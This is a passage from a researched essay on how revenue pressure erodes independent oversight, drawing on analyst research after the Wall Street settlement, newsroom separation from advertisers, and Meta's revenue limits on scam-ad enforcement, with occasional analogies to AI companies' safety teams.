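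Some of the favoritism may also have shifted to the "top pick" label, which analysts began to use extensively for their best ideas after the settlement. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* found that companies given the label were more likely to be banking clients. Top picks were also better investments than ordinary "buy" recommendations, so the label was not simply a favor to clients. But only institutional investors could tell the good top picks from the bad ones.

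### Rule 2241 and the Toys "R" Us case

In 2015, Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) replaced the industry rules that performed badly in Larocque's study. FINRA is the body through which US brokerages regulate themselves under SEC supervision. Under the rule, as FINRA's president, Robert Cook, describes it in *Time to Move On*, bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay. Analysts may not solicit banking business, and their pay may not depend on their contribution to banking. Firms must disclose conflicts and maintain information barriers, but they can design the barriers and decide when a conversation needs a chaperone. The rule covers the surviving settlement banks and more than 250 other firms, with some exemptions for those that do very little banking.

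The year before, FINRA had fined ten firms for breaking the older rules. They had used their analysts, and the promise of favorable research, to compete for work on a planned share offering by the retailer Toys "R" Us. Several of the firms, but not all, were bound by the settlement. Cook argues that the settlement had therefore failed to prevent the misconduct, while FINRA's rules allowed it to punish every firm involved.

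The argument is fair but limited, because the settlement no longer contained the relevant term by then. According to Posner, in 2010 a court removed the settlement's ban on soliciting banking business because industry rules contained a comparable ban. The rule that failed to deter the ten firms was therefore the industry's own. The settlement's remaining terms, including chaperoned conversations and separate budgets, also failed to stop those of the ten firms that had signed it.

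The case also shows that competition can weaken a company's firewall. A bank that kept its analyst from helping to win a deal risked losing it to a bank that didn't, even if its managers sincerely believed in independent research. An industry-wide ban can remove that disadvantage if firms expect their rivals to obey it.

### How the settlement ended

The settlement allowed for its terms to be replaced or changed later. Under Addendum A, a new SEC or industry rule would replace any term it was expressly meant to supersede. For terms still in force after October 1, 2008, the parties expected the SEC to agree to changes a bank requested unless it believed the changes were against the public interest.

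The banks soon asked to end the restrictions. The SEC refused, but did not object to removing some of them. In March 2010 the court dropped several terms that seemed to duplicate industry rules, including those on analysts' pay and on soliciting business. It kept the physical separation and the limits on bankers' influence over budgets and coverage. It also rejected a proposal to let bankers ask analysts about market trends without a chaperone.

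In June and December 2025 the banks moved to end the settlement's remaining terms, and on December 5 the SEC (2025) consented, subject to court approval. In its court filing, the SEC did not join the banks' motion but agreed, citing Rule 2241, that the change was in the public interest. Nobody opposed the motion. The federal court in New York has since approved it, according to Cook, so the settlement's restrictions no longer apply.

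The banks had a reasonable case. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, they argued that Rule 2241 already dealt with the same conflicts, and that a second set of rules for a few banks added costs without protecting investors any better. Their competitors didn't bear those costs. Some of the prohibitions were also hard to defend. A banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public research call, or listen silently while an analyst questioned a company's managers. In a statement reproduced in Markets Media's *SEC Amends Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda added that the terms came from an enforcement case and had never gone through public comment.

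Levitt, long out of office, objected in the Wall Street Journal, especially to the loss of the chaperones. In a 2003 interview for Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix*, he had dismissed the settlement as meaning little without complete separation of research from banking. Cook replies that Rule 2241 also requires barriers and that firms can still use chaperones where they make sense. They can, but a banker who wants to speak privately with an analyst is more likely to get the chance if the bank itself decides whether a third person must be in the room.

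Larocque's findings give some support to Levitt's side, since the bias persisted where only industry rules applied, but they aren't conclusive because the data end in 2009 and Rule 2241 is newer and broader than the rules in force then. Cook also points out that regulators have kept bringing research cases under their own rules and brought none under the settlement. That could mean the settlement had become redundant, or that it was preventing the worst behavior at the banks it covered. Repeating Larocque's comparison in a few years, with the former settlement banks as the group whose rules changed, could help show which explanation is right.

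The replacement may itself become weaker. *Form Meets Function* (July 2025), from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, recommended updates to Rule 2241 while the banks were already citing that rule as a reason to end the settlement. FINRA now plans to streamline its research rules "consistent with applicable statutes". It held a roundtable in January 2026 and was still gathering opinions in the last quarter of that year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 sets a minimum by requiring safeguards between research and banking. Still, FINRA needs only the SEC's approval to change its rules, whereas changing the settlement's terms would have required a judge's permission.

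### Paying for research that no longer wins deals

Separation also removed the main reason banks had paid generously for research. Suppose a research department costs $100 million a year, brings in $60 million in trading commissions and helps to win $70 million in banking fees. It appears to make a profit of $30 million. If managers may no longer count the banking fees when they set its budget, it appears to lose $40 million and becomes an obvious place to cut. The bank's accounts don't include the value of honest ratings to investors.

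*Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (IR Impact, 2014) says the settlement ended the business model behind much of equity research. One alternative that developed afterwards was issuer-sponsored research, in which the company under study pays for the report. That arrangement seems unlikely to make research more independent.

The settlement's effect on the total amount of research is less clear. Uyeda says it is "not a coincidence" that Wall Street has produced much less research since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies. Cook, who also supported ending the settlement, cites a 2022 SEC staff study that confirmed the decline but attributes it to various factors. The settlement covered only twelve banks, and European rules also changed how investors pay for research. Neither Uyeda nor Cook compares the decline at those banks with the decline elsewhere, which would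 show how much the settlement contributed.

Separating analysts from their own firm's bankers can also leave other pressures, such as the hope of a job at another bank, in place or even strengthen them. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who cover banks, and who might therefore want a job at one of the companies they write about. Their first earnings forecast of the year for a possible future employer tended to be relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic, so that the bank had a lower forecast to beat when it announced its results. The pattern became stronger after the settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

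Addendum A did little to prevent banks from underfunding research. It controlled who set the research budget and what they could consider, but it set no minimum, so a bank could comply fully and still give research very little money. The rule on independent research offered stronger, though temporary, protection. It required each bank to commit a stated sum over five years, and a consultant whom the bank could not overrule decided what to buy.

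A separated alignment team could have the same problem. The product department will readily sponsor research that makes a model more useful to customers, but not a test that may delay a release. If the team has to justify its budget by its contribution to products, it will have a reason to choose the first kind of work. The company could instead commit a fixed share of its total spending to the team for several years, and have a board committee check that the money arrives. The product department could not then cut the team's budget in response to an unwelcome finding. However, the company would waste some money in years when the team had little worth doing, and the team's budget would still fall if the company's total spending fell.

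## Professional norms that keep advertisers out of the newsroom

Newspapers have long kept editors apart from advertising staff, as the settlement did with analysts and bankers, but by custom instead of court order. *We no longer live in a time of separation* (Cornia, Sehl and Nielsen, 2018) traces the custom to the first half of the 19th century, when newspapers in much of Europe and North America began to depend on the market instead of on political backers. Advertisers wanted special treatment and owners wanted profits, so many publishers separated the staff responsible for articles from the staff responsible for revenue. Journalists call this the separation of church and state.

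The Los Angeles Times' *Crossing the Line* (1999), an investigation of the paper by its own media critic, David Shaw, describes how large American papers kept advertising separate from news. The top editor had the last word on articles, business managers ran advertising, and the publisher oversaw both. Advertising staff could tell an advertiser the general subject of an issue, but most editors refused to give them a list of the stories, let alone the reporters' names, because an advertiser who knew a reporter's name could call that reporter. Advertising staff could also produce an "advertorial", a section whose articles say whatever the paying advertiser wants, as long as the paper labeled it as advertising.

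Enforcing such rules by law would be risky, since a government that can decide who supervises editors can use that power against its critics. Newspapers relied instead on their reputations and on the kind of people who become journalists. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, argue that the profession condemned favors for advertisers because they could be so profitable. They add that journalists typically accept less pay than they could earn elsewhere because they value serving the public, and many would see no point in the job if they had to slant their articles. Postrel (2000), in *The Ethics of Boosterism*, quotes Shaw's similar observation that a typical business expects everyone to work toward better financial results, but reporters and editors feel that their first loyalty lies elsewhere.

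A custom like this is cheap and needs no outside monitor. It does need executives who know about it and respect it.

### The Staples Center magazine

Mark Willes took over Times Mirror, the parent company of the Los Angeles Times, in 1995 after 15 years at a cereal company. He promised to "use a bazooka, if necessary" on the wall between news and business, and he appointed business managers for individual sections of the paper to bring in more readers and advertising. In 1999 he made Kathryn Downing publisher. She came from legal publishing and, like Willes, had never worked at a newspaper before joining the company.

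By then the paper had agreed to become a "founding partner" of the Staples Center, a new sports arena in downtown Los Angeles. The asking price was $2 million to $3 million a year from each partner for five years. Money was tight at the Times, so the two sides settled on about $1.6 million a year: $800,000 in cash, $500,000 in free advertising and roughly $300,000 from joint projects whose profits they would share. The contract listed a special section of the newspaper as an example of a joint project.

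Meanwhile, John Lindsay, the managing editor responsible for the Sunday magazine, opposed devoting a whole issue to the arena's opening. Michael Parks, the top editor, overruled him because he considered the arena important to the revival of downtown. Parks knew about the partnership but says he did not know about the shared profits. Lindsay had attended a meeting where most participants say copies of the contract were available, but he says he didn't look at his. Parks never read the contract either. "They don't read our stories," he said afterwards. "I don't read their contracts." The sports department was less strict about the separation and sent the advertising staff a list of more than 20 planned stories with the reporters' names.

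Parks thinks he learned of the profit-sharing around September 14, and he told Downing it was unacceptable. The printers did not start on most of the magazine until September 21, but neither Parks nor Downing stopped the magazine or told readers about the arrangement. The 168-page issue appeared on October 10. Most of the newsroom found out about the arrangement more than two weeks later from the New York Times, and over 300 journalists signed a petition demanding an apology.

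Downing apologized. She said she had deliberately kept the arrangement from Parks because she believed the articles would be independent if no journalist knew about it. This information barrier may have worked as she intended, since no editor admits to having heard about the profits before the editorial work was finished. But it also kept the arrangement from the people most likely to object. John McKeon, the head of advertising, had worked in newspapers for more than 20 years and knew about the arrangement early, but he objected only that the magazine would not earn enough. According to a colleague, he suggested just sending the arena a check, which would have been better because the arena would not have shared in the profits from the paper's coverage of it.

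A one-way barrier around an AI safety team could fail in the same way, by hiding contract terms that reviewers should object to, such as a promise to deliver a model before anyone has tested it. Someone outside the sales department has to read the contracts and know enough about safety to recognize a bad one.

Willes blamed the affair on too little communication between departments. Editors at other papers partly agreed, saying it could not have happened to them because their news and business sides talked regularly, although none had dismantled the wall as thoroughly as he had. Staff turnover probably contributed too, because a rule that exists mainly in the heads of experienced staff can be lost when they leave, even if nobody decides to drop it. So many senior executives left around that time that the New York Times printed the paper's masthead with 12 of its 21 top names crossed out.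 One who left was Jeffrey Klein, who had supervised the early negotiations. A former publisher told Shaw that Klein would never have allowed the profit-sharing.

The paper handled its own investigation much better. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Business Deal Done*, Shaw controlled the report together with his editor, a retired managing editor. The report drew on interviews with more than 125 people, and Parks, Downing and Willes could not read it before publication. In January 2000 the paper also created a post to oversee guidelines for cooperation between news and business, according to OC Weekly.

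It is less clear whether the old norm stopped a second deal. The arena's president had proposed sharing profits from a special section on the 2000 Democratic convention. In the Los Angeles Times' *Another Staples-Like Proposal Was Made to Times* (1999), Parks says he told Downing that there could be no such arrangement, and both say the idea had been dropped before the scandal broke. But four people who met with Downing in mid-October, including McKeon and the president of the convention's host committee, did not recall the idea being rejected.

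### Time Inc. and the Telegraph

In October 2013, Time Inc., the publisher of Time and People, was preparing to split from Time Warner and become an independent public company. It announced that editors would start reporting to the group presidents, who ran the business side of the magazines (Time Inc., 2013). The editor-in-chief, Martha Nelson, left, and one of her predecessors, Norman Pearlstine, returned as chief content officer. TheWrap's *Martha Nelson Exits Time Inc. as Part of Exec Shakeup* said he would have "a dotted line responsibility for editors", which usually means some oversight without being the main boss. Marketing Dive reported that management believed the change would make each magazine more nimble.

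The settlement with the banks prohibited the equivalent arrangement for research analysts. The new reporting lines don't prove that any Time Inc. editor softened an article, and the company later put its editors back under an editorial boss. In July 2016 it announced that all its US editors would report to Alan Murray, the editor of Fortune, who was succeeding Pearlstine, according to Fortune (2016). The same announcement promoted the company's studio for branded content, a business it was expanding. The studio makes articles and videos for advertisers and deliberately makes them resemble journalism.

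A more serious accusation came in February 2015, when Peter Oborne, chief political commentator of Britain's Daily Telegraph, resigned over its meager coverage of leaked records that showed HSBC helping wealthy clients avoid tax. In *Why I have resigned from the Telegraph*, Oborne (2015) called the coverage "a fraud on its readers". By his account, as summarized by Poynter (2015), the paper had earlier published six articles from an investigation of the bank, and its investigative reporters were then ordered to destroy all their emails and documents on the subject. HSBC suspended its advertising, and from early 2013 the paper discouraged critical stories, hoping to win the bank back. Oborne also claimed that the chief executive had conceded that advertising could outweigh editorial priorities, according to The Drum's *Telegraph columnist claims paper suppressed HSBC tax scandal to protect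 ad revenues* (2015).

The publisher called this "an astonishing and unfounded attack" (Ramsay, 2015, *Was Peter Oborne right about the Telegraph's coverage of the HSBC scandal*). Two days after the resignation, the paper wrote that it "makes no apology" for its coverage and accused the BBC, the Guardian and their "ideological soulmates" in the Labour Party of promoting the allegations (Poynter, 2015).

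Oborne gave up a prominent job to make his accusation, which lends it some weight. But editors of a conservative paper could have sincerely believed that their rivals were exaggerating the story, and readers can't tell from thin coverage which explanation is right. Separating the two requires comparing coverage of many advertisers and non-advertisers.

### Measuring advertisers' influence

Reuter and Zitzewitz made such a comparison for mutual funds. Funds are a good test case because there are thousands of them and their fees and past returns are public, so researchers can check whether an advertiser's fund was simply better. They studied recommendations between 1997 and 2002 in three personal finance magazines and in fund columns in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

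Money magazine published an annual list of 100 recommended funds. In an average year, 84% of the fund companies that had spent more than $1 million on ads in Money had at least one fund on the list, compared with 7% of those that had not advertised there. Part of this gap is because big advertisers run more funds, but an individual fund from a heavy advertiser was still more than twice as likely to appear, at 3.0% against 1.3%.

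To account for other differences, Reuter and Zitzewitz estimated an equation for each publication, which in simplified form is

chance of a mention = α + γ·(advertising in this publication) + β·(other characteristics)

The equation compares funds of the same type in the same month. The other characteristics include fees, past returns, size, independent star ratings and the fund company's total spending on advertising. The equation includes total spending because good funds might advertise more everywhere. The coefficient γ measures the remaining link between mentions and advertising in that publication.

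γ was clearly positive at all three magazines and indistinguishable from zero at the two newspapers. Reuter and Zitzewitz then predicted each magazine's favorable picks twice, once with the estimated γ and once with γ set to zero, to see how many would change.

| Publication | Fund advertising per year | Share of its advertising income | Predicted picks that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's | $12.2 million | 28% | 23% |
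| SmartMoney | $8.7 million | 16% | 22% |
| Money | $22.1 million | 15% | 8.5% |
| Wall Street Journal | $48.5 million | 3.8% | no effect found |
| New York Times | $14.0 million | 1.1% | no effect found |

The Journal took more money from fund companies than any of the magazines did, so the amount of money can't explain the pattern. The share of advertising income that came from fund companies fits much better. But five publications are too few to be sure, and the newspapers differed in other ways. The Journal's column mostly reported news and rarely recommended anything, so it had fewer chances to favor advertisers.

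At the two magazines that published negative mentions, more advertising went with more positive mentions but not more negative ones. If the magazines had been covering advertised funds because readers wanted to read about them, advertisers should have received more criticism too. Companies that had recently started advertising in Money were also more likely to make its list than companies that had not. Reuter and Zitzewitz think influence is the most likely explanation, but concede that they cannot rule out others without a random source of variation in advertising.

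This influence may not have required an order or even a conscious decision. A former reporter at one of the magazines said that a common method was to run a database search and then choose among the eligible funds, partly by which had senior people available to quote. When large advertisers visited the magazine's offices on business, they made a point of meeting reporters, so a reporter could use this method honestly and still favor them.

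Advertising seems to have cost readers little, because the funds it pushed off the lists would have performed about as well as the ones that replaced them. The magazines' favorable picks did no better than average, and readers of Kiplinger's and SmartMoney would have done better with the cheapest funds. Reuter and Zitzewitz note, however, that favoring last year's winners over funds with low fees might itself be a favor to advertisers, in which case the cost to readers was larger.

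Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, studied how US newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Recalls help separate the influence of advertisers from that of readers, because a manufacturer wants less coverage of its recall and the people driving its cars want more. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised more regularly with them over the previous two years, and the effect was stronger for severe recalls. The study also found suggestive evidence linking lower coverage to more fatal accidents.

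The bias was weaker where newspapers competed with each other for readers, who can switch newspapers if one leaves things out. It was stronger where online platforms competed with newspapers for advertising, since a newspaper that is losing advertisers has more reason to please those that remain.

### From separation to planned cooperation

As advertising moved online, many newspapers began to openly give up the separation between news and business. In 2017, Cornia and colleagues interviewed 41 senior editors and managers at 12 newspapers and commercial broadcasters in six European countries. Nearly all of them described the separation as a thing of the past, and few missed it. They instead described what the researchers call a norm of integration, under which journalists should collaborate with business staff, adapt to change and understand how their work earns money.

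A Polish newspaper moved a business unit into the newsroom, and the unit's staff attended all the meetings. At a Finnish paper, a manager said editors increasingly accepted journalists writing sponsored articles, which would have been unthinkable five years earlier. An editor at another Finnish paper wanted reporters to become "subscription sellers". One manager recalled a journalist who quit, saying he was a journalist and could not make money.

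Business staff can also influence editors through shared measures of success. Digital Spy, an entertainment site owned by Hearst, began judging its editorial work by a measure of reading time and scrolling that it had created for branded content, according to *Navigating the blurred lines between commercial and editorial teams*. Across Hearst, branded content consistently scored higher than editorial content on this measure, which gives editors who have to improve their scores an obvious model to imitate.

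A serious argument for integration is that a newspaper that can't pay its way may end up relying on a rich owner, a political party or the state, any of which could interfere more than an advertiser would. Nielsen (2018) distinguishes integration from putting editors under commercial control, and says that integration, like the old wall, aims to protect professional autonomy. On this view, open cooperation between editors and business staff under agreed rules is safer than relying on a separation the company can no longer afford. The Staples affair gives this view some support, since a single frank conversation in March could have prevented it.

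In the interviews, Cornia and colleagues found plenty of cooperation but no shared understanding of which decisions business staff could influence. An Italian editor thought the advertising department could suggest subjects that would attract advertisers, provided that journalists decided how to cover them. A Finnish editor regarded political coverage as "sacred" but was much more relaxed about lifestyle articles. Letting advertisers affect the choice of subjects is risky, because the bias in recall coverage lay largely in what newspapers left out.

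Cornia and colleagues chose interviewees who had worked on new digital products, often in joint teams, and expected ordinary reporters to be less enthusiastic, so the sample wasn't neutral. Interviews also can't show whether coverage changed. Repeating the recall study at newspapers that had adopted joint teams and at similar ones that hadn't would be a much better test of the defenders' claim.

### What helped some outlets resist

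The best-supported protection is to avoid depending on any one group of advertisers. Suppose a bank threatens to withdraw $2 million of advertising. A newspaper with $200 million in income would lose 1% and can probably refuse the bank's demands, but a magazine with $10 million would lose a fifth and might have to lay off staff. The editors of both may be equally principled. Reuter and Zitzewitz's figures fit this explanation, although they measure dependence on a whole industry rather than a single company.

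Subscriptions help because they make a newspaper answer to readers, who generally want to know if a car has faulty brakes. The evidence for this is indirect, mainly the finding that competition for readers reduces bias. Subscriptions create revenue pressure too, as the Finnish "subscription sellers" illustrate, and a newspaper may hesitate to publish what its subscribers would hate to read. Refusing advertising doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Consumer Reports accepts no ads, yet the stock funds it recommended did slightly worse than average before adjusting for risk. Diversified income also doesn't restrain an owner, which is one reason some newspapers have ownership arrangements such as the Guardian's Scott Trust.

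A newspaper with a valuable reputation has more to lose from a scandal. In a trade magazine's poll about the Staples deal, 51% of the 60 publishers who replied found the profit-sharing acceptable, but none of those with a circulation above 500,000 did. The sample was small, and publishers gave up nothing by disapproving of someone else's deal. More importantly, reputation protects readers only if somebody notices the bias. Even with seven years of data, Reuter and Zitzewitz could estimate the annual performance of a magazine's picks only to within a percentage point or two, so an ordinary subscriber had no chance of detecting favoritism from the picks' performance. Most of the Times's own staff learned of the Staples deal from a rival newspaper, and the argument about HSBC started only after an insider resigned.

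Diversified income would protect an alignment team less than it protects a newsroom. A newspaper's advertisers want different favors, so a bank that advertises has little interest in whether the paper plays down a story about a car recall. An AI company's customers mostly all want a better model soon. Having thousands of them makes it easier to refuse any one of them special treatment, but the pressure to release the model remains.

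## Revenue limits on trust-and-safety enforcement at platforms

Meta has millions of advertisers, so losing one has little effect on its income, but a stricter rule against fraudulent ads can cut off thousands of paying customers at once. In early 2025, the staff who remove those ads worked under a revenue guardrail, which limited how much revenue their decisions could cost the company.

A trust-and-safety team writes the rules on what users and advertisers may post, builds software to detect violations and employs people to review doubtful cases. But it seldom controls the product itself. Growth teams typically have more say over what appears in the feed, and the advertising department runs the auction that decides which ads people see. A serious safety measure therefore usually changes something another team controls.

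A platform's launch review can, in effect, let revenue staff block a safety measure. Suppose a trust-and-safety team wants the feed to stop promoting posts that make people furious. Engineers make the change for 1% of users and compare them with everyone else for two weeks. At the launch review, managers look at the effects on angry posts, visits, time spent and ad revenue. If visits have fallen by half a percent, the growth team can object to the change without disputing that the posts are harmful.

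The growth team also has better data. A platform can measure a small drop in visits within days, but a scam may take months to do its damage, and many victims never report it. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, testified that very short experiments were common practice at the company, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's measurement problem, applied to a committee instead of one employee.

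### Ranking changes and the civic integrity team

In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a score based on likes, comments and reshares. Its own researchers found that the score rewarded outrage, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. She later told colleagues that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the score.

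The New York Times described a similar compromise in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020). Facebook had asked users which posts were "bad for the world" and trained software to predict their answers. When engineers strongly demoted those posts, people saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. The engineers then demoted a larger set of posts more gently. People saw more objectionable posts than under the stronger demotion, but visits did not fall, and the company approved the gentler version.

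In this case users had already given their opinion of the posts, so Facebook had less need to judge quality by visits. It could still reasonably argue that a drop in visits can indicate a problem with quality as well as income, because people visit less when they like a product less.

Facebook's civic integrity team, which worked on elections and political misinformation, had professional norms somewhat like a newsroom's. Its members subscribed to an informal oath to "serve the people's interest first, not Facebook's", according to Time's *How Facebook Forced a Reckoning* (2021). In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up the team and moved its staff to other groups. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team who later leaked thousands of internal documents, took this as a sign that the company thought the danger had passed. Guy Rosen, the executive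 in charge of integrity, said Facebook had merged the team into a larger one so that its election work could help with other subjects, such as health.

Both accounts may be partly right. Specialists who sit closer to product engineers can get problems fixed sooner, and OpenAI has made the same argument about its reorganized safety teams. But the civic integrity staff lost their own leader and goals, so they could no longer argue as a group in launch reviews. The firewall eroded when the company dissolved the team, though the public evidence doesn't establish that revenue was the reason. Haugen also linked the decision to the Capitol riot five weeks later, but the timing alone can't show that the team would have made a difference.

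### Meta's guardrail

The best evidence on revenue guardrails comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained. Reuters published the first article about them, by Jeff Horwitz, on November 6, 2025, and another, by Horwitz and Engen Tham, on December 15. The Pulitzer Prizes reproduce both articles as prize-winning work.

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of the year. Meta's revenue for those six months was about $90 billion, so the limit was

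0.0015 × $90 billion = $135 million

In a typical six months, Meta earned $3.5 billion from scam ads that it thought carried "higher legal risk", such as those falsely claiming to represent a celebrity or a well-known brand. The $135 million guardrail was about 4% of that, though the $3.5 billion comes from a November 2024 document, so the periods may not match exactly. The guardrail also counted income from legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake, so the team could not use all of it on scams. If a fifth of the blocked income came from legitimate ads, $108 million was left for scams, or about 3% of the $3.5 billion.

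Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support him. The company estimated that ads for scams and other banned products had brought in 10.1% of its revenue in 2024, and executives wanted that share down to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That cut of 2.8 percentage points is nearly 19 times the 0.15% figure and would be hard to achieve under a strict cap unless legitimate advertisers quickly bought most of the vacated space. But the manager overseeing the team wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and told staff to be cautious, and even a soft limit can influence people who have to explain why they exceeded it.

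Some kind of limit is sensible, because a faulty detection system could ban thousands of honest shops, and a sudden fall in revenue may be the first sign of the mistake. But such a fall should pause enforcement until someone has checked whether the bans were correct. A six-month cap restricts correct bans as well. An AI company could create the same problem by capping the share of customers' requests that its misuse filters may refuse, without checking how many of those requests were dangerous.

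### How sure Meta had to be

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. A simple calculation shows how cautious that is. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, H the harm that a ban would prevent if so, and L the loss from banning an honest business. A ban does more good than harm when

p·H > (1 − p)·L

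Banning an advertiser and leaving it active do equal expected harm when the probability of fraud is p = L/(L + H), where L is the harm from a wrongful ban and H is the harm from missing a fraudster. If the two harms are equal, the company should ban at any probability above 50%. A 95% threshold makes sense only if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster. That might be true for a small bakery that gets all its customers through Instagram and loses its account before Christmas. It is much harder to defend for an average advertiser if H includes the savings lost by people who click on fraudulent ads.

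Meta was more patient with big customers. According to Reuters, a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. Concern for honest businesses also can't explain this difference, because repeated strikes should make a company more certain of fraud, however much the advertiser spends.

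Meta charged suspected scammers more if they fell below the 95% threshold. Advertisers bid for space in an auction, and from 2024 a likely scammer had to outbid the others by a margin, which Meta called a penalty bid. If an honest advertiser bids $10, for example, Meta might require a suspect to bid $15 to win. A scammer who expects to make $12 from the ad would lose the auction, while one who expects to make $20 would still win and pay Meta the extra $5. Meta then runs fewer scam ads but earns more from each one, and those that remain are likely to be for the scams that take the most money from their victims.

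Stone said the policy was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower ad revenue overall. But the policy still gave Meta a financial interest in advertisers it believed were probably criminals.

Written rules can restrict enforcement too. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's policies. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to a Meta presentation. These included fake concert tickets and job ads from people pretending to be large technology companies.

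The safety staff were also short of resources. In 2023, as Meta invested heavily in virtual reality and AI, managers told them to restrict their use of computing power and "keep the lights on". Each week that year, users filed about 100,000 valid reports of scammers messaging them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. The staff aimed to reduce that share to no more than 75%.

### Fines compared with income

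Meta expected to pay penalties of up to $1 billion over scam ads. It earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskier ones, or $1 billion every seven or eight weeks. According to the November 2024 document, this income almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads", and the leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

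The comparison somewhat overstates Meta's gain, because when Meta removes a scam ad, the next-highest bidder usually takes the space. Meta loses only the difference between the two bids, and Reuters did not report an estimate of that difference. Still, an executive who believed these figures would see little financial reason to spend more on enforcement.

Stone said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* compares this with Google, which removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, but notes that no platform publishes how common scams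 are. The fall in user reports is encouraging but ambiguous, because people also stop reporting ads when their reports lead to no action.

The leaked documents are a selection, and outsiders can't tell what the rest contain. That weakens any conclusion about how hard Meta tries overall, but it matters less for specific facts Meta has not disputed, such as the 95% threshold.

### The team for Chinese advertisers

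China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets its companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta earned more than $18 billion from these advertisers in 2024 and calculated that about 19% of that money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It created an anti-fraud team, which reduced the share to 9% in the second half of that year. At 2024's level of sales to these advertisers, that reduction would cut revenue by about $1.8 billion a year, before counting revenue from any legitimate ads that replaced the banned ones.

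According to a late 2024 document, the team was then "asked to pause" its work as a result of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. In February 2025, managers dropped the aim of making Chinese ads as clean as those from elsewhere and sought only to keep China's share of global harm from rising. By the middle of that year, banned ads were back to about 16% of Meta's Chinese revenue.

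Stone said that Meta had always intended the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure. He said Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. The closure could reflect an honest disagreement about where to assign staff, and Reuters could not learn exactly what Zuckerberg had said. That explanation is less convincing for Meta's decision to lift its freeze on new agencies, which it did to "unlock" revenue. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, reports that Meta reinstated 4,000 agencies. They brought in $240 million a year, about half of it from ads that broke Meta's safety rules. Meta restored the freeze in late 2024, so enforcement partly recovered.

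An episode in May 2025 shows how growth staff influenced day-to-day enforcement. Safety staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month, mostly through large Chinese agencies with special protection. When Meta's software flagged one of these agencies' ads, it kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing a few accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, but first wanted to confirm that the growth staff would not object. Stone said these numbers weren't final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

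The safety staff in this exchange had already reduced their proposal to a tenth of the problem and were still asking permission. Nobody had to overrule them, so the exchange would not appear in a record of formal vetoes. The anti-fraud team is a clearer case of erosion than civic integrity, because it had made expensive decisions and Meta then closed it, though the company disputes the reason.

### What happened when the law required verification

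Platforms can make fraud harder by checking advertisers' identities, so that a banned scammer can't simply return under another name. Meta has required this for political ads since 2018, after Russian advertisers posed as Americans during the 2016 election. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90%.

Meta also considered universal verification. According to a Reuters article of December 31, 2025, reprinted in Carrier Management, it could have introduced verification in any country within six weeks. The company estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, or $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. Policy staff planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, then postponed the announcement and later canceled it. Meta adopted what the documents called a "reactive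 only" stance, accepting universal verification only where lawmakers required it.

Taiwan's 2023 law required verification for advertisers of financial products. In 2024, dissatisfied with Meta's progress, regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers and told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta earned about $342 million a year in Taiwan from ads that broke its rules, so fines on 1,900 ads would have equaled a year of that income. Meta's staff calculated that disobeying would cost more than leaving the market, and the company hurried to comply.

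In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported much larger falls over the year, of 96% for investment scam ads and 94% for ads impersonating someone. But the ministry counted two types of scam over a longer period, during which Taiwan also began scanning Meta's ads with its own AI system and opened a website for public reports. Meta's figure is therefore the better guide to the initial effect of verification alone, while the ministry's figures better show what a determined government can achieve by combining several measures.

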